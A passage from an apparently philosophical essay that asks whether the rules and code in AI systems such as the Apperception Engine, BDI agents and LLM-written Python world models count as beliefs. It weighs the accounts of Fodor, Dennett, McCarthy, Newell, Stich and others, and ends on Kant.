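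Later designs moved some of this general knowledge out of the plans. de Silva, in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, describes agents that have a library of action rules as well as beliefs and plans. Each rule lists what becomes true and what stops being true when the agent performs an action, a format that comes from the early planning program STRIPS. A rule for pouring boiling water could look like this:

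`pour(X) : teabag_in(X) ← tea_in(X) ; empty(X)`

This rule means that if X contains a tea bag and the agent pours water into X, then X will contain tea and no longer be empty. The rule covers every cup, including one with an empty tea bag, for which it is false. It closely resembles a causal rule in the Apperception Engine, but covers only changes the agent makes itself. The agent can use such rules to check in advance whether a plan would work. If the cup ends up holding only hot water, an engineer can point to the sentence that was wrong.

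These systems support Evans's claim. The designers of dMARS drew the line between belief and procedure where he did. The agents de Silva describes, some of which can look ahead, also have general statements about the effects of actions. But d'Inverno and colleagues remark that an agent's beliefs may be as simple as the variables in a Pascal program. That fits the earlier finding that a stored number can have a truth condition even though the command that stored it has none.

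### World models written as Python

The contrast between rules and procedures is hardest to maintain for world models written as code. A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. Since about 2024, researchers have had language models write world models in ordinary Python. The language model could instead make each prediction itself, but *CASSANDRA* (2026) cites evidence that language models are unreliable at checking the preconditions and effects of actions, and calling one at every step of a plan is slow and expensive.

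WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis (2024), was one of the first of these systems. A language model writes one Python program for the whole environment and repairs the program when its predictions are wrong. Evans and colleagues had contrasted their own rules with Ellis's picture-drawing programs.

Whether the if-statements in such a program work as rules depends on how they share memory. These two are about a light with three positions:

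```
if light.position == 3:
    light.position = 1
if light.position == 1:
    light.position = 2
```

Each looks like one of the engine's causal rules. The first seems to mean that a light in position 3 will be in position 1 next, and the second that a light in position 1 will be in position 2 next. Both are true of the lights. But the program moves a light from position 3 to position 2 in a single step, because the second statement reads the number that the first has just changed. Swapping the two statements removes the error. So translating an if-statement into a rule this way is safe only if the statement reads the old state and no other statement can overwrite that state first.

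*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to WorldCoder, meets that condition. It has a language model write hundreds of small Python programs instead of one large one. In a video game, a typical program covers one regularity, such as that the player dies on touching a skull, or that the player's horizontal velocity is −2 if the action is "left" and the player is on a platform. Each program predicts some features of the next moment from the history so far, without using any other program's output. If a program sets no value for a feature, the system treats all values as equally likely, so the program doesn't affect the prediction of that feature.

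This differs from ordinary Python, and in one respect from the engine. In ordinary code, a variable keeps its value until a command changes it, so an imperative language has something like the frame axiom built into its memory. In PoE-World, a feature that no program predicts could take any value at the next step. If things tend to stay as they are, one of the small programs has to predict that.

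To combine the programs, the system raises each one's probability for an outcome to the power of that program's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1:

`p(next | history) ∝ p₁(next | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history)^θ₂ × …`

Suppose a light is on and two programs predict its next state. One predicts that it will be off, and gives "off" a probability of 0.9. The other predicts that it will stay as it is, and gives "off" a probability of 0.2. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the product for "off" is 0.9 × √0.2, or about 0.40, and the product for "on" is 0.1 × √0.8, or about 0.09. After rescaling, the light has an 82% chance of being off. Multiplying the programs' predictions in a different order gives the same result.

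The weights don't behave like degrees of belief in the small programs. With a weight of 2, the first program on its own would give "off" a probability of nearly 99%, more than the 90% it predicts. Two copies of it with a weight of 1 each would do the same. The system fits all the weights together to make the observations as probable as possible, so a program's weight depends partly on which other programs are present. A low weight might mean that a law is false, or only that another program already covers it. The system deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold.

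Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a rearranged version of each. The system saw a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each original game and none for the rearranged versions. The score in Pong is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a score above 0 in Montezuma's Revenge means the player got the key.

| Method | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
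|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still loses at Pong, and a standard reinforcement learner plays far better with enough training. But PoE-World was the only method to get the key in Montezuma's Revenge, even though its model predicted the whole next scene correctly in only 31% of random test frames from that game, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's. It predicted 76% of individual features correctly, compared with 58%. PoE-World also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes. These hardly changed its prediction accuracy, but with them the planner succeeded in five of nine attempts instead of two.

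The models also differed in content. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map, and in some cases it included bullets that the game doesn't have. PoE-World's model had over 4,000 lines and limited how the player moves on platforms and ladders. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe a world model of this kind as "an interpretable interface for describing beliefs about how the world works". They also note that dividing a model into small parts is separate from writing it in code, since programs can be monolithic and neural networks can have separable parts.

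*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) makes the resemblance to rules explicit. Its system, OneLife, has a language model write Python "laws", each with a precondition and an effect. The precondition is true or false of a state and an action. The effect gives probabilities only for the features that the law covers. For example, one law applies when a player tries to move and predicts only the player's position, while another covers the random movements of a zombie. The language model proposes many laws, some of them wrong, and fitting the laws' weights pushes those of the wrong ones towards zero. OneLife learned from a single run through a survival game, without rewards or instructions, and predicted the game better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

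Khan and colleagues took preconditions and effects from classical planning, but used Python instead of PDDL, the field's standard declarative language. They found that language models write Python much better and that PDDL descriptions of their game became too large. These reasons for choosing a procedural language had nothing to do with whether the laws were claims.

A law of this kind, written in Python, shows that Evans is wrong if he means that procedural languages can't have what he calls declarative decomposability. A line inside the law, such as `player.velocity = -2`, still isn't a general claim, because the condition is on another line, but the law as a whole is. It can be false of the game, and its meaning doesn't depend on where it comes in the list. Procedural languages don't guarantee this property, as WorldCoder's single program shows, but a programmer can organise code to have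 it.

These programs also show that we may not be able to tell from a line's form whether it is a command. The line `light.position = 1` could turn the dial in a machine that controls a real one, but in a world model it records a prediction, because the memory it changes represents what will happen next. A rule worded like the ACT-R one, "if the light is in position 3, set it to position 1", would likewise be a prediction inside a simulator.

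### Whole games in code

In other world models, only larger units can be read as claims. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote Python functions for the effect of each move, the legal moves, the scores and what each player can see. The researchers turned every recorded move into a test and sent failures back to the model until the code passed all the tests or the budget ran out. A standard search program then used the finished code to choose moves.

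Across ten games, four of them new, this method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself in nine. For the games with hidden information, the accuracy of the code was as follows:

| Game | Tests passed in training | Correct on new moves | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
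| Hand of war (new) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure at gin rummy to the game's multi-stage scoring. The results for Bargaining and Hand of war are more relevant here, because that code passed every test in training and still got some new moves wrong, so it describes the game wrongly somewhere. A failed test shows that the function for applying a move is wrong about one case, but not which line caused the error.

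The whole function can be read as a general claim about which state follows each legal move in each state. Ellis's one-line rule for the English progressive, the stem plus "-ing", was the same kind of claim. A long function may contain loops, temporary values and corrections, as the two-light procedure does, but these are not separate claims about the game. The code can therefore be read as beliefs one function at a time. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), where smaller language models produce such code, the list of functions is short: the effect of an action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player observes.

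Games with hidden cards need one more function, which invents a possible history of the game that fits what the player has seen. Lehrach and colleagues use the technical term "belief state" for the probabilities of the hidden possibilities. If anything here counts as a belief, it is the distribution of histories the function would produce over many calls, which isn't written down anywhere. A single invented history isn't a belief that the opponent holds the cards it shows, since the next call may produce different ones.

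Code of this kind has become cheap. The experiments in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) cost about $2 in total. The paper reports code for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that predicted every tested move correctly. Combined with a search program, the code beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. But as the title suggests, a model that passes every prediction test can still be a poor basis for play.

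### Knowing how and knowing that

A procedure might also contain beliefs that don't depend on what its individual lines say. Ryle denied that knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths about it, and the designers of dMARS follow that usage when they call plans know-how. In "Knowing How" (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are right, an agent that knows how to make tea thereby knows at least one truth about making tea.

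Stanley and Williamson's argument starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to buy milk knows, of some place, that one can buy milk there. Sentences with "knows when" and "knows whom" work the same way, and Stanley and Williamson see no reason to treat "knows how" differently. On their view, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

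Ryle had argued that a view like this leads to a regress. If acting intelligently required first considering a truth, then considering it would also be an act that could be done intelligently or stupidly, and doing it intelligently would require considering a further truth. Stanley and Williamson reply that people use what they know without a separate act of considering it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door usually just turns the knob. The engine avoids Carroll's regress in a similar way, since the solver applies a rule without needing another rule for applying it.

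A more serious difficulty is that Hannah might watch a film of a cyclist and learn that *that* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and still not know how to ride one. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has to think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", which the film doesn't give her. The main reply, which the philosopher John Koethe made in 2002, is that this answer is circular. Hannah and an experienced cyclist may know the same truth. If the only difference is that the cyclist grasps it practically, and grasping it practically amounts to knowing how to ride, then the theory has assumed what it was supposed to explain.

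Both positions are easy to state for plans in a belief-desire-intention agent. A plan in de Silva's notation has a goal, a context condition and a body. We can read it as the claim that when the condition holds, carrying out the body is a way to achieve the goal. This claim is general, and the tea plan's version is false if the tea bags are empty. On Stanley and Williamson's view, each plan in the library might correspond to one general belief. The two-light procedure would correspond to the belief that running this loop is a way to reproduce the lights' pattern. Neither `b := a` nor "add water to cup" corresponds to a proposition on either view, so Evans's claim about single lines doesn't depend on which view is right.

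Koethe's objection looks strong when we apply it to a machine. We could store the atom `way(plan7, make_tea)` in a second agent that has no copy of plan 7. That agent would have a sentence with the right content but couldn't make tea. Storing more sentences about plan 7 wouldn't help unless they amounted to the plan itself and the agent had an interpreter that could run it. The first agent may still believe that plan 7 is a way to make tea, but that belief would not explain how it makes tea, because the plan and the interpreter already do.

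## What a stored sentence must do to count as a belief

An encyclopaedia contains many true sentences but has no beliefs. Its sentences have truth conditions, which anyone who knows the language can work out. If an editor corrects the date of a battle, the encyclopaedia becomes more accurate, but nobody would say that it has changed its mind. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) imagined a trip-planning program that has to work out what travel agents and airline computers know. The program would also need a way to treat the information in books, and he suggested crediting books with "a passive form of knowledge". A learned theory printed on paper is passive in the same way. If its rules are a system's beliefs, that must be because of something they do in the machine.

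### Smith's two conditions

Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, described what the rules might have to do. His "knowledge representation hypothesis", which he thought most AI researchers of the time accepted, is that every intelligent machine contains structures that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally read the structures as stating, in propositions, what the machine knows.
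- Whether or not anyone reads them that way, the structures play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

"Formal" means the machine reacts to the shapes of the symbols and not to their meanings. Smith's example is a machine that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. We would credit it with this knowledge because of how it answers questions about where dinosaurs lived, or how it responds to theories about why they died out. According to the hypothesis, the machine contains a structure that we can read as "dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and that structure leads the machine to answer as it does.

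Smith did not endorse the hypothesis. He saw no reason to think that all knowledge takes this form, and he doubted that anyone could even build a machine whose knowledge did. The hypothesis also predicts what we will find inside a machine that we already credit with knowledge, whereas we have the stored sentences and want to know whether they are beliefs.

Even so, the two conditions are a useful test. The encyclopaedia meets the first and fails the second. A search engine that prints the encyclopaedia's sentence about dinosaurs is a harder case, because the sentence does cause letters to appear on the screen. But the search engine would print any other sentence in the same way, and this one has no effect on its answers to other questions about dinosaurs.

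The Apperception Engine's rules do better. Suppose someone changes the conclusion of the stored rule `p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)` from p1 to p2. In English, the new rule means that a light in position 3 goes back to position 2, so we would expect each light to alternate between off and on once it has gone off. When the interpreter runs the edited theory, light *a* does read on, off, on, off. The edit changes the trace as its English translation would lead us to expect, although the interpreter has no access to the translation. Smith thought it almost a joke that programmers call such a program an interpreter. A Lisp interpreter can work out that 2 plus 3 is 5 without any information that the numeral 2 stands for a number.

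Meeting both conditions isn't enough, because rejected rules also meet them briefly while the solver works out their consequences. People also work out what would follow from things they don't believe. The engine keeps only the chosen theory and uses that theory's trace to fill the gaps in the record. So for a stored sentence to count as a belief, the system must at least keep relying on it.

### Stored rules and compiled rules

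The engine stores its rules as data, whereas ILASP, the rival rule learner, makes each candidate rule a program clause that can be switched on or off. Evans calls the engine's rules interpreted and ILASP's compiled. He prefers interpretation for its efficiency, but the difference might also affect whether the rules count as beliefs.

One reason to think it does comes from Fodor's language of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that a complex mental sentence has parts, which occur in someone's mind whenever the sentence does. The engine's stored rules have parts in this sense, because the solver builds them from symbols such as p3, which appears in both `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` and `p3(X) → off(X)`. An ILASP switch has no parts. Turning on switch 3,817 might add the first of these rules, but the number 3,817 doesn't contain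 p2 or p3.

However, the clause next to the switch contains them, and the solver applies that clause. The rule has moved from the data into the program, where it is still a readable sentence. If both systems returned the same six rules and derived the same trace from them, it would be strange to say that only one system believed the rules.

A compiler could go further and turn the six rules into the two-light procedure, or into machine instructions, and then discard the rules. The new program would run faster and give the same readings, but it would contain nothing that an observer could read as `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)`. Someone who cares mainly about what a system does will probably say it still has the beliefs. But another program could have searched the stored rules for every one that mentions p3, or replaced one rule and left the rest alone, and the compiled program doesn't allow either.

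In this debate, philosophers and computer scientists usually call stored rules explicit and compiled ones implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* list David Kirsh (1990) as a critic of the standard way of drawing that distinction. Kirsh proposed that information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it directly, whether or not an observer can find it written down. By that measure, the compiled procedure might represent a light's next position more explicitly than the rules do, because it computes the position in fewer steps.

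Evans doesn't require a judgement to be a stored sentence. He discusses the Neural Logic Machine, a neural network whose general rules are spread over a large array of numbers rather than written as clauses. Nobody can turn these rules into short sentences, but they still apply to every object in every situation. Evans says he chose explicit rules because people can read and check them, and because a program can inspect them to test whether a theory meets the unity conditions. These are good reasons for building the engine as he did, but they concern what people and other programs can do with the rules. They don't show that a system without explicit rules has no beliefs.

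### Goals, action and revision

Evans acknowledges that the engine has no desires, goals or intentions, and that it doesn't act. "It just sits there, thinking, like a sentient tree," he writes. Someone who wants milk and believes that the nearest shop is shut will go to another one. The engine's rules don't guide action in this way, and it has no goal that would be affected if the lights stopped behaving as the rules predict.

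A theory is easy to connect to action. Suppose a shutter should be open whenever light *a* is on. A small program could look up the current step in the trace and open the shutter if it finds `on(a)`. A false rule would then open the shutter at the wrong moment. In a more ambitious example, Hanna Pasula, Luke Zettlemoyer and Leslie Kaelbling gave the rules from an earlier rule learner to a planner, which earned more reward when the rules were more accurate. Adding a planner or a shutter doesn't change the rules themselves. So if a belief has to guide action, whether a stored rule is a belief can depend on what someone connects to it later.

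A deeper problem is that the engine doesn't revise its theories. It receives the whole record at once, and if another reading arrives, it discards its theory and builds a new one from the longer record. Suppose it has the six-rule theory of the two lights, and light *a* turns out to be on at step 11, though the theory implies it is off. The engine doesn't register the conflict until someone starts another run. The new theory might have a third light instead of hidden dials. It might also have an invented predicate called p3 that has nothing to do with the old p3, in which case we couldn't say whether the engine had kept its old belief about position 3. A person whose prediction fails usually keeps most of their beliefs and changes a few. Evans hopes to make the engine more like this by having it keep a range of theories, because the simplest theory of ten steps may be a poor starting point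 for a theory of eleven.

Some philosophers treat sensitivity to evidence as a test of belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses Tamar Gendler's version of this test and argues that the states people express in words meet it only imperfectly. That seems right, since people often keep an opinion after seeing good evidence against it, so we shouldn't require the engine to be perfectly sensitive either. But a finished theory isn't sensitive to new evidence at all. The engine is very sensitive to it if we count running it again with that evidence, but then the states that respond are not the ones we started with.

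### Fodor's belief box

On Fodor's account, which Evans follows, someone believes that the light is on if they have a mental sentence that means the light is on and stand in the right relation to it. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) quotes Fodor's summary that having an attitude such as belief is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". Philosophers often picture this relation as a box. A sentence in a person's "belief box" serves as a premise in their reasoning and combines with their desires to produce action. The same sentence in their "desire box" has different effects. Printing a sentence in an encyclopaedia does not by itself put it in anyone's belief or desire box.

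The engine has only one box. Its rules serve as premises, but it has no desires for them to combine with and no separate box for things it merely supposes. We could therefore read the whole theory as a supposition, so that the engine concludes only that if the lights work like this, then light *a* was off at step 5. Fodor left it to psychology to find out exactly what a sentence in the belief box does, so his account doesn't settle whether a sentence that guides inference but not action is a belief. Under the broad definition it is, because a belief only has to guide what a system infers *or* does.

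Commands have no truth conditions, so no command in the two-light procedure could go in the belief box. The numbers the procedure stores are better candidates.

Fodor also had to deal with beliefs that nobody has ever put into a mental sentence. For example, most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, although few have considered it. He answered by limiting his account to cases in which a belief affects someone's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan for those cases: "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A belief about elephants on Jupiter has no effects until somebody raises the question, so it doesn't need a mental sentence before then.

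### The chess program and its queen

The best-known objection to this account comes from Dennett's review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. Dennett reports that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Bringing out the queen early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack it with less valuable pieces and gain time when it retreats. The designer's remark was useful because players who heard it could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no part of the rival program contained anything like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

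Dennett doesn't explain how the program came to play like this, but it could easily happen. Suppose a program prefers positions in which its pieces can move to more squares in total. After both sides open by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. If it goes three squares out along the open diagonal, it can move to 14. The knight move that most players prefer adds two squares for the knight and one for the rook but takes three away from the queen, so the total stays the same. A queen move gives the highest total. The code counts squares the same way for every piece and contains no instruction about the queen.

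Fodor's reply distinguishes representations from the rules for manipulating them. The chess program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some rules about how pieces move, but it never looks up a rule about bringing the queen out early. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reply, a rule needs to be explicitly represented only when consulting it is one of the causes of what the system does. People likewise usually follow the rules of logic without consulting them. The engine's rules meet this standard because its interpreter looks them up at every step, but the preference for an active queen does not, because it is only a consequence of how the chess program works.

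This reply protects Fodor's account, but it doesn't show that the designer was wrong to say "thinks". We can check the remark by asking how the program would play under different rules. In medieval chess, the queen moved only one square at a time, diagonally. An early queen move would then open up few squares, so the square-counting program would usually leave its queen on its starting square, while a program that consulted a stored rule, "get the queen out early", would bring it out anyway. The two programs would play ordinary openings similarly, so the designer's description was a good rule of thumb for opponents, but "it thinks that pieces should have plenty of squares" would have been more accurate. We can tell the two attributions apart without finding either sentence in the code.

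McCarthy thought Dennett had credited chess computers with too much in an earlier discussion. He held that the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess, and that this explained many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished between believing the laws of logic and merely using them, since believing them requires a language that can express sentences about sentences. The engine uses its rules of inference but can't state them, so on McCarthy's view it would not believe them either.

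### Three beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy's own account does not require a machine to store sentences. He wrote that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

His simplest example is a thermostat, which he credits with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He credits it with no other beliefs, not even one about whether the heat is on. He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold" to have the first belief, because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat.

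McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He used the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. His own heating system better shows why the talk is useful. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the fault turned out to be a stuck valve, but asking about their beliefs still helped him organise the search.

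A larger example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides a computer's time among many users. If it won't run a user's program, it may believe that the user doesn't want to run the program, that the program has just run, or that the user's quota is exhausted. McCarthy notes that someone can often test these possibilities while understanding surprisingly little of the code. Such a system is a large procedural program that many people have altered over the years. A false belief about a quota is a sensible diagnosis even when no line of the code expresses that belief.

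To keep people from ascribing any beliefs they like, McCarthy gives criteria that apply to a whole set of beliefs. The set should include some obvious consequences of its members, change reasonably as observations come in, and be fairly consistent. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set is better if it explains just as much, so we don't ascribe beliefs to stones.

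For a program that reasons from stored sentences, McCarthy hoped these criteria would pick out those sentences, and he wrote that it would be embarrassing if they favoured an entirely different set. The example of the two lights comes close to such a case. Suppose a system stores the six-rule theory with its hidden dials. An observer could instead credit it with the rival theory of a third, unseen light, which gives the same readings. The system's internal states also repeat every three steps, and the observer could match each state to a different arrangement of the three lights. The rival theory has fewer rules and starting facts in total, so the preference for fewer beliefs favours a theory the system doesn't store.

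McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cipher, where we rarely find two different solutions unless the message is very short. Ten steps of two lights make a very short message, so several sets of beliefs may do equally well. In such cases, he proposes that the system believes only what all the good sets have in common. A system with the six-rule theory would then believe that light *a* is off at step 5, but it would have no belief about dials or a third light. This is almost the opposite of Evans's reading, on which each stored rule is a belief. Someone willing to inspect the system's internals can avoid this conclusion by counting only the stored theory as good, but that brings back the requirement that beliefs be stored sentences.

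This approach differs most from Smith's second condition when someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat's state no longer affects the heating, but McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone to repair it. Under Smith's condition, a belief has to affect behaviour, so the disconnected thermostat has no more beliefs than a thermometer.

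### The intentional stance, the knowledge level and dispositions

Dennett argues that we can predict a system in three ways. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it works as its designers intended, or take what he calls the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. To take the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, a system that we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs, however it stores its information.

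Dennett gives the example of a frog that catches flies, where every consideration of what the frog's states do for it favours attributing one belief. On Fodor's picture, the frog might really believe something else. Dennett denies that this is possible, because he holds that no further fact could show the attribution to be wrong. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's description of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although talk about them is "practically indispensable".

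Fodor's and Dennett's views bear differently on Evans's claim that people "can interpret" a rule as a belief but not a line of a procedure. For Fodor, a person can interpret a sentence as a system's belief and be mistaken, because the sentence may not be in the belief box. For Dennett, a successful interpretation is about all there is to having a belief. But he interprets whole systems, never single lines of code, so a procedure that opens a shutter at the right times qualifies as having beliefs as easily as a set of rules that does the same.

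The intentional stance is of little use for the engine considered by itself. The engine doesn't act, so there is nothing for its beliefs to explain except its output. Someone who knew how the engine was designed would predict that output better by running the theory than by treating the engine as a rational agent that wants to make sense of the record and prints what it believes.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, reached a similar position as an engineer. In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), he argued that we can describe a computer system at a level above its circuits, symbols and programs. At this level, an agent has goals, actions and knowledge, and it chooses an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is whatever we must ascribe to the agent to explain its behaviour by this principle. Newell did not require this knowledge to be true, so it is close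 to what philosophers call belief.

Knowledge in Newell's sense has no location in the program. Stored rules and compiled procedures are both at the symbol level, and either can give an agent the same knowledge. Without goals or actions, the engine has no knowledge in this sense, however many true rules it contains. Attaching the shutter would give the engine some knowledge about the lights, but attaching it to the two-light procedure instead would do the same for that procedure.

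On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be inclined to act, think and react in certain ways. Eric Schwitzgebel developed a detailed version in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002). He thinks that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that we expect in someone who has it. Someone who believes that the light is off will be inclined to say so, to look for the switch when they want to read, to infer that the room is dark, and to feel surprise if they find it bright. When a person matches only part of the stereotype, Schwitzgebel says, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief.

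The engine matches only a small part of any stereotype. It derives further facts about the lights and prints what amounts to an assertion, but it doesn't act, and there is no reason to think it feels surprise. The two-light procedure matches about as much, though it can't infer anything about the lights that its loop doesn't already compute. On this view, both programs have something slightly like a belief, but it makes no sense to ask which line is the belief, because a disposition belongs to the whole system.

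### Information cut off from general inference

These accounts might seem to count too many states as beliefs. People store a lot of information that guides what they do but that few would call belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives an example from an experiment by Bela Julesz. Each of the viewer's eyes sees the same random pattern of black and white dots, except that part of one pattern is shifted sideways. The viewer sees that part floating in front of the rest or behind it, but can't say why. Some state in the visual system must carry the information about the shift, and it leads the viewer to believe that some dots look nearer, but the viewer has no belief about the shift itself. Stich calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief.

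Stich names two differences between these states and beliefs. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any conclusion. To illustrate the second difference, he assumes that everyone who speaks a language has its grammar rules stored in some form. A linguist might believe that if a certain rule *r* is part of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist can infer that Chomsky is mistaken if they also believe *r*, but not if they merely have *r* stored, as every speaker does.

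The engine has no counterpart to a conditional of that kind, because its rules can't refer to rules. It also never infers a rule from other stored sentences. In this respect, its rules are more like the speaker's stored grammar than like the linguist's belief. The interpreter can, however, derive a ground atom from other atoms, and that atom can then satisfy a condition in any rule that mentions it. So by Stich's second test, facts about particular lights are closer to beliefs than the general rules are, although Evans and colleagues made their claim about the rules.

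The engine applies its rules in inference, so they are beliefs if only beliefs can take part in inference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman accepted that principle. He argued that perception involves inference from the very beginning, with the stimulation of the retina supplying premises, and concluded that there is some reason to say that the perceiver believes those premises. Stich agrees that much of perception may well be inference, but thinks this would show that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. If Stich is right, the engine's use of its rules as premises doesn't show that they are beliefs.

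Stich's position seems better, because Harman's removes a distinction that we need. Believing a rule of grammar lets a linguist do many things that an ordinary speaker can't, and if we also called the speaker's state a belief, we would need another word for the difference. But Stich's tests are hard to apply to such a small system, because a subdoxastic state is cut off from a large body of beliefs, and the engine has no such body. Its theory resembles a single specialised part of a mind, with no general reasoner to use its results.

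Martin Davies later proposed a third test, that a believer must have the concepts that make up the belief. The thermostat fails this test, as McCarthy in effect concedes in his remark about "too cold". The engine arguably passes, because the same symbol `off` appears in several rules and can combine with the name of any light.

### What the accounts imply for the two programs

The table compares the six-rule theory, run by its interpreter, with the two-light procedure. Neither has a shutter or any other goal attached.

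| Account | The six-rule theory | The two-light procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences (Fodor) | The rules are beliefs if guiding inference is enough | No line is a belief, though the stored numbers may be |
| Useful ascription (McCarthy) | Beliefs about whether the lights are on, but doubtful for hidden dials | The same |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Little reason to ascribe any | The same |
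| Knowledge level (Newell) | No knowledge without goals | The same |
| Dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | A slight match to the stereotype | A slightly weaker match |
| Integration and access (Stich) | Facts come closer than rules, and neither clearly passes | The stored numbers are subdoxastic at best |

Attaching a shutter to each program changes several of these judgments. Both systems now act at the right moments to achieve a goal, so on Newell's view both know when light *a* is on, and on Dennett's view we can say that both believe that it is on. The second system is entirely procedural, and it has this belief even though none of its lines is a belief.

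Evans claims that a command such as `b := a` is not a belief, and no account in the table treats it as one. But his contrast between two kinds of program depends heavily on Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences a system consults, which allows the rule set to have general beliefs about the lights but not the procedure. On most of the other accounts, what a system believes depends mainly on what it does, and the two programs produce the same readings. Anyone who keeps the contrast has to accept that compiling the six rules into a loop would destroy the system's beliefs about the lights without changing any of its predictions.

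## Whether the meaning belongs to the system or to its reader

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The belief that a light is on is about the light, and so is the label "on" beside its switch, but the label is about the light only because people use it that way. In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), the philosopher John Haugeland called this derivative intentionality, meaning that a thing inherits its content from something else. His example is a secret signal, whose meaning comes from an agreement between two people. The agreement may have inherited its meaning too, but the chain has to end somewhere, so some things must have original intentionality, which is not inherited. If the engine's rules have only the derivative kind, a reader who calls them beliefs is finding a meaning that people put there.

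In his thesis, Evans restates the distinction in terms of "counting as", an idea from social life. Chess players count pushing a horse-shaped piece of wood as moving a knight, and a sergeant may count a soldier's running away as desertion. On Evans's definition, a system has original intentionality if it counts its own states as representing something, and derivative intentionality if someone else counts them that way. When the mercury in a barometer rises, we count this as representing higher air pressure, but the barometer can't count anything as anything. Evans also holds that the thermostat, which McCarthy credited with three beliefs, responds "blindly" and has no representation of the temperature.

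Evans's version is stricter than Haugeland's distinction, which requires only that the meaning isn't inherited. A frog's visual signal that a fly is near might get its meaning from evolution, without an interpreter, though the frog presumably never counts the signal as a representation. Evans's version also risks a regress. To count a reading as representing a light, a system apparently has to represent the reading and the light already, and if it must first count those as representations too, it can never begin. Evans therefore needs an account of counting something as a representation that doesn't presuppose representation, and he looks for one in Kant.

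### From sensor readings to a world

Evans reads Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* as asking what any physical system would have to do to experience a world. Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, gives an answer that we can put in five steps:

1. The senses deliver separate readings, which are not yet arranged in objective space and time.
2. To have experience, the system must unify these readings itself.
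3. Unifying them means linking them by relations, for instance that one came before another, or that two are incompatible.
4. These links describe the world, and not just the order in which readings arrived, only if rules make them necessary. So a change needs a causal rule, and an incompatibility needs a constraint.
5. A system whose readings, links and rules together meet the unity conditions has experience of a single world.

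Kant's example of a house helps with step 4. Someone standing close to a large house sees its parts one after another, but the parts all exist at once. The order of the views belongs to the viewer, and the views alone don't show which orders belong to the world.

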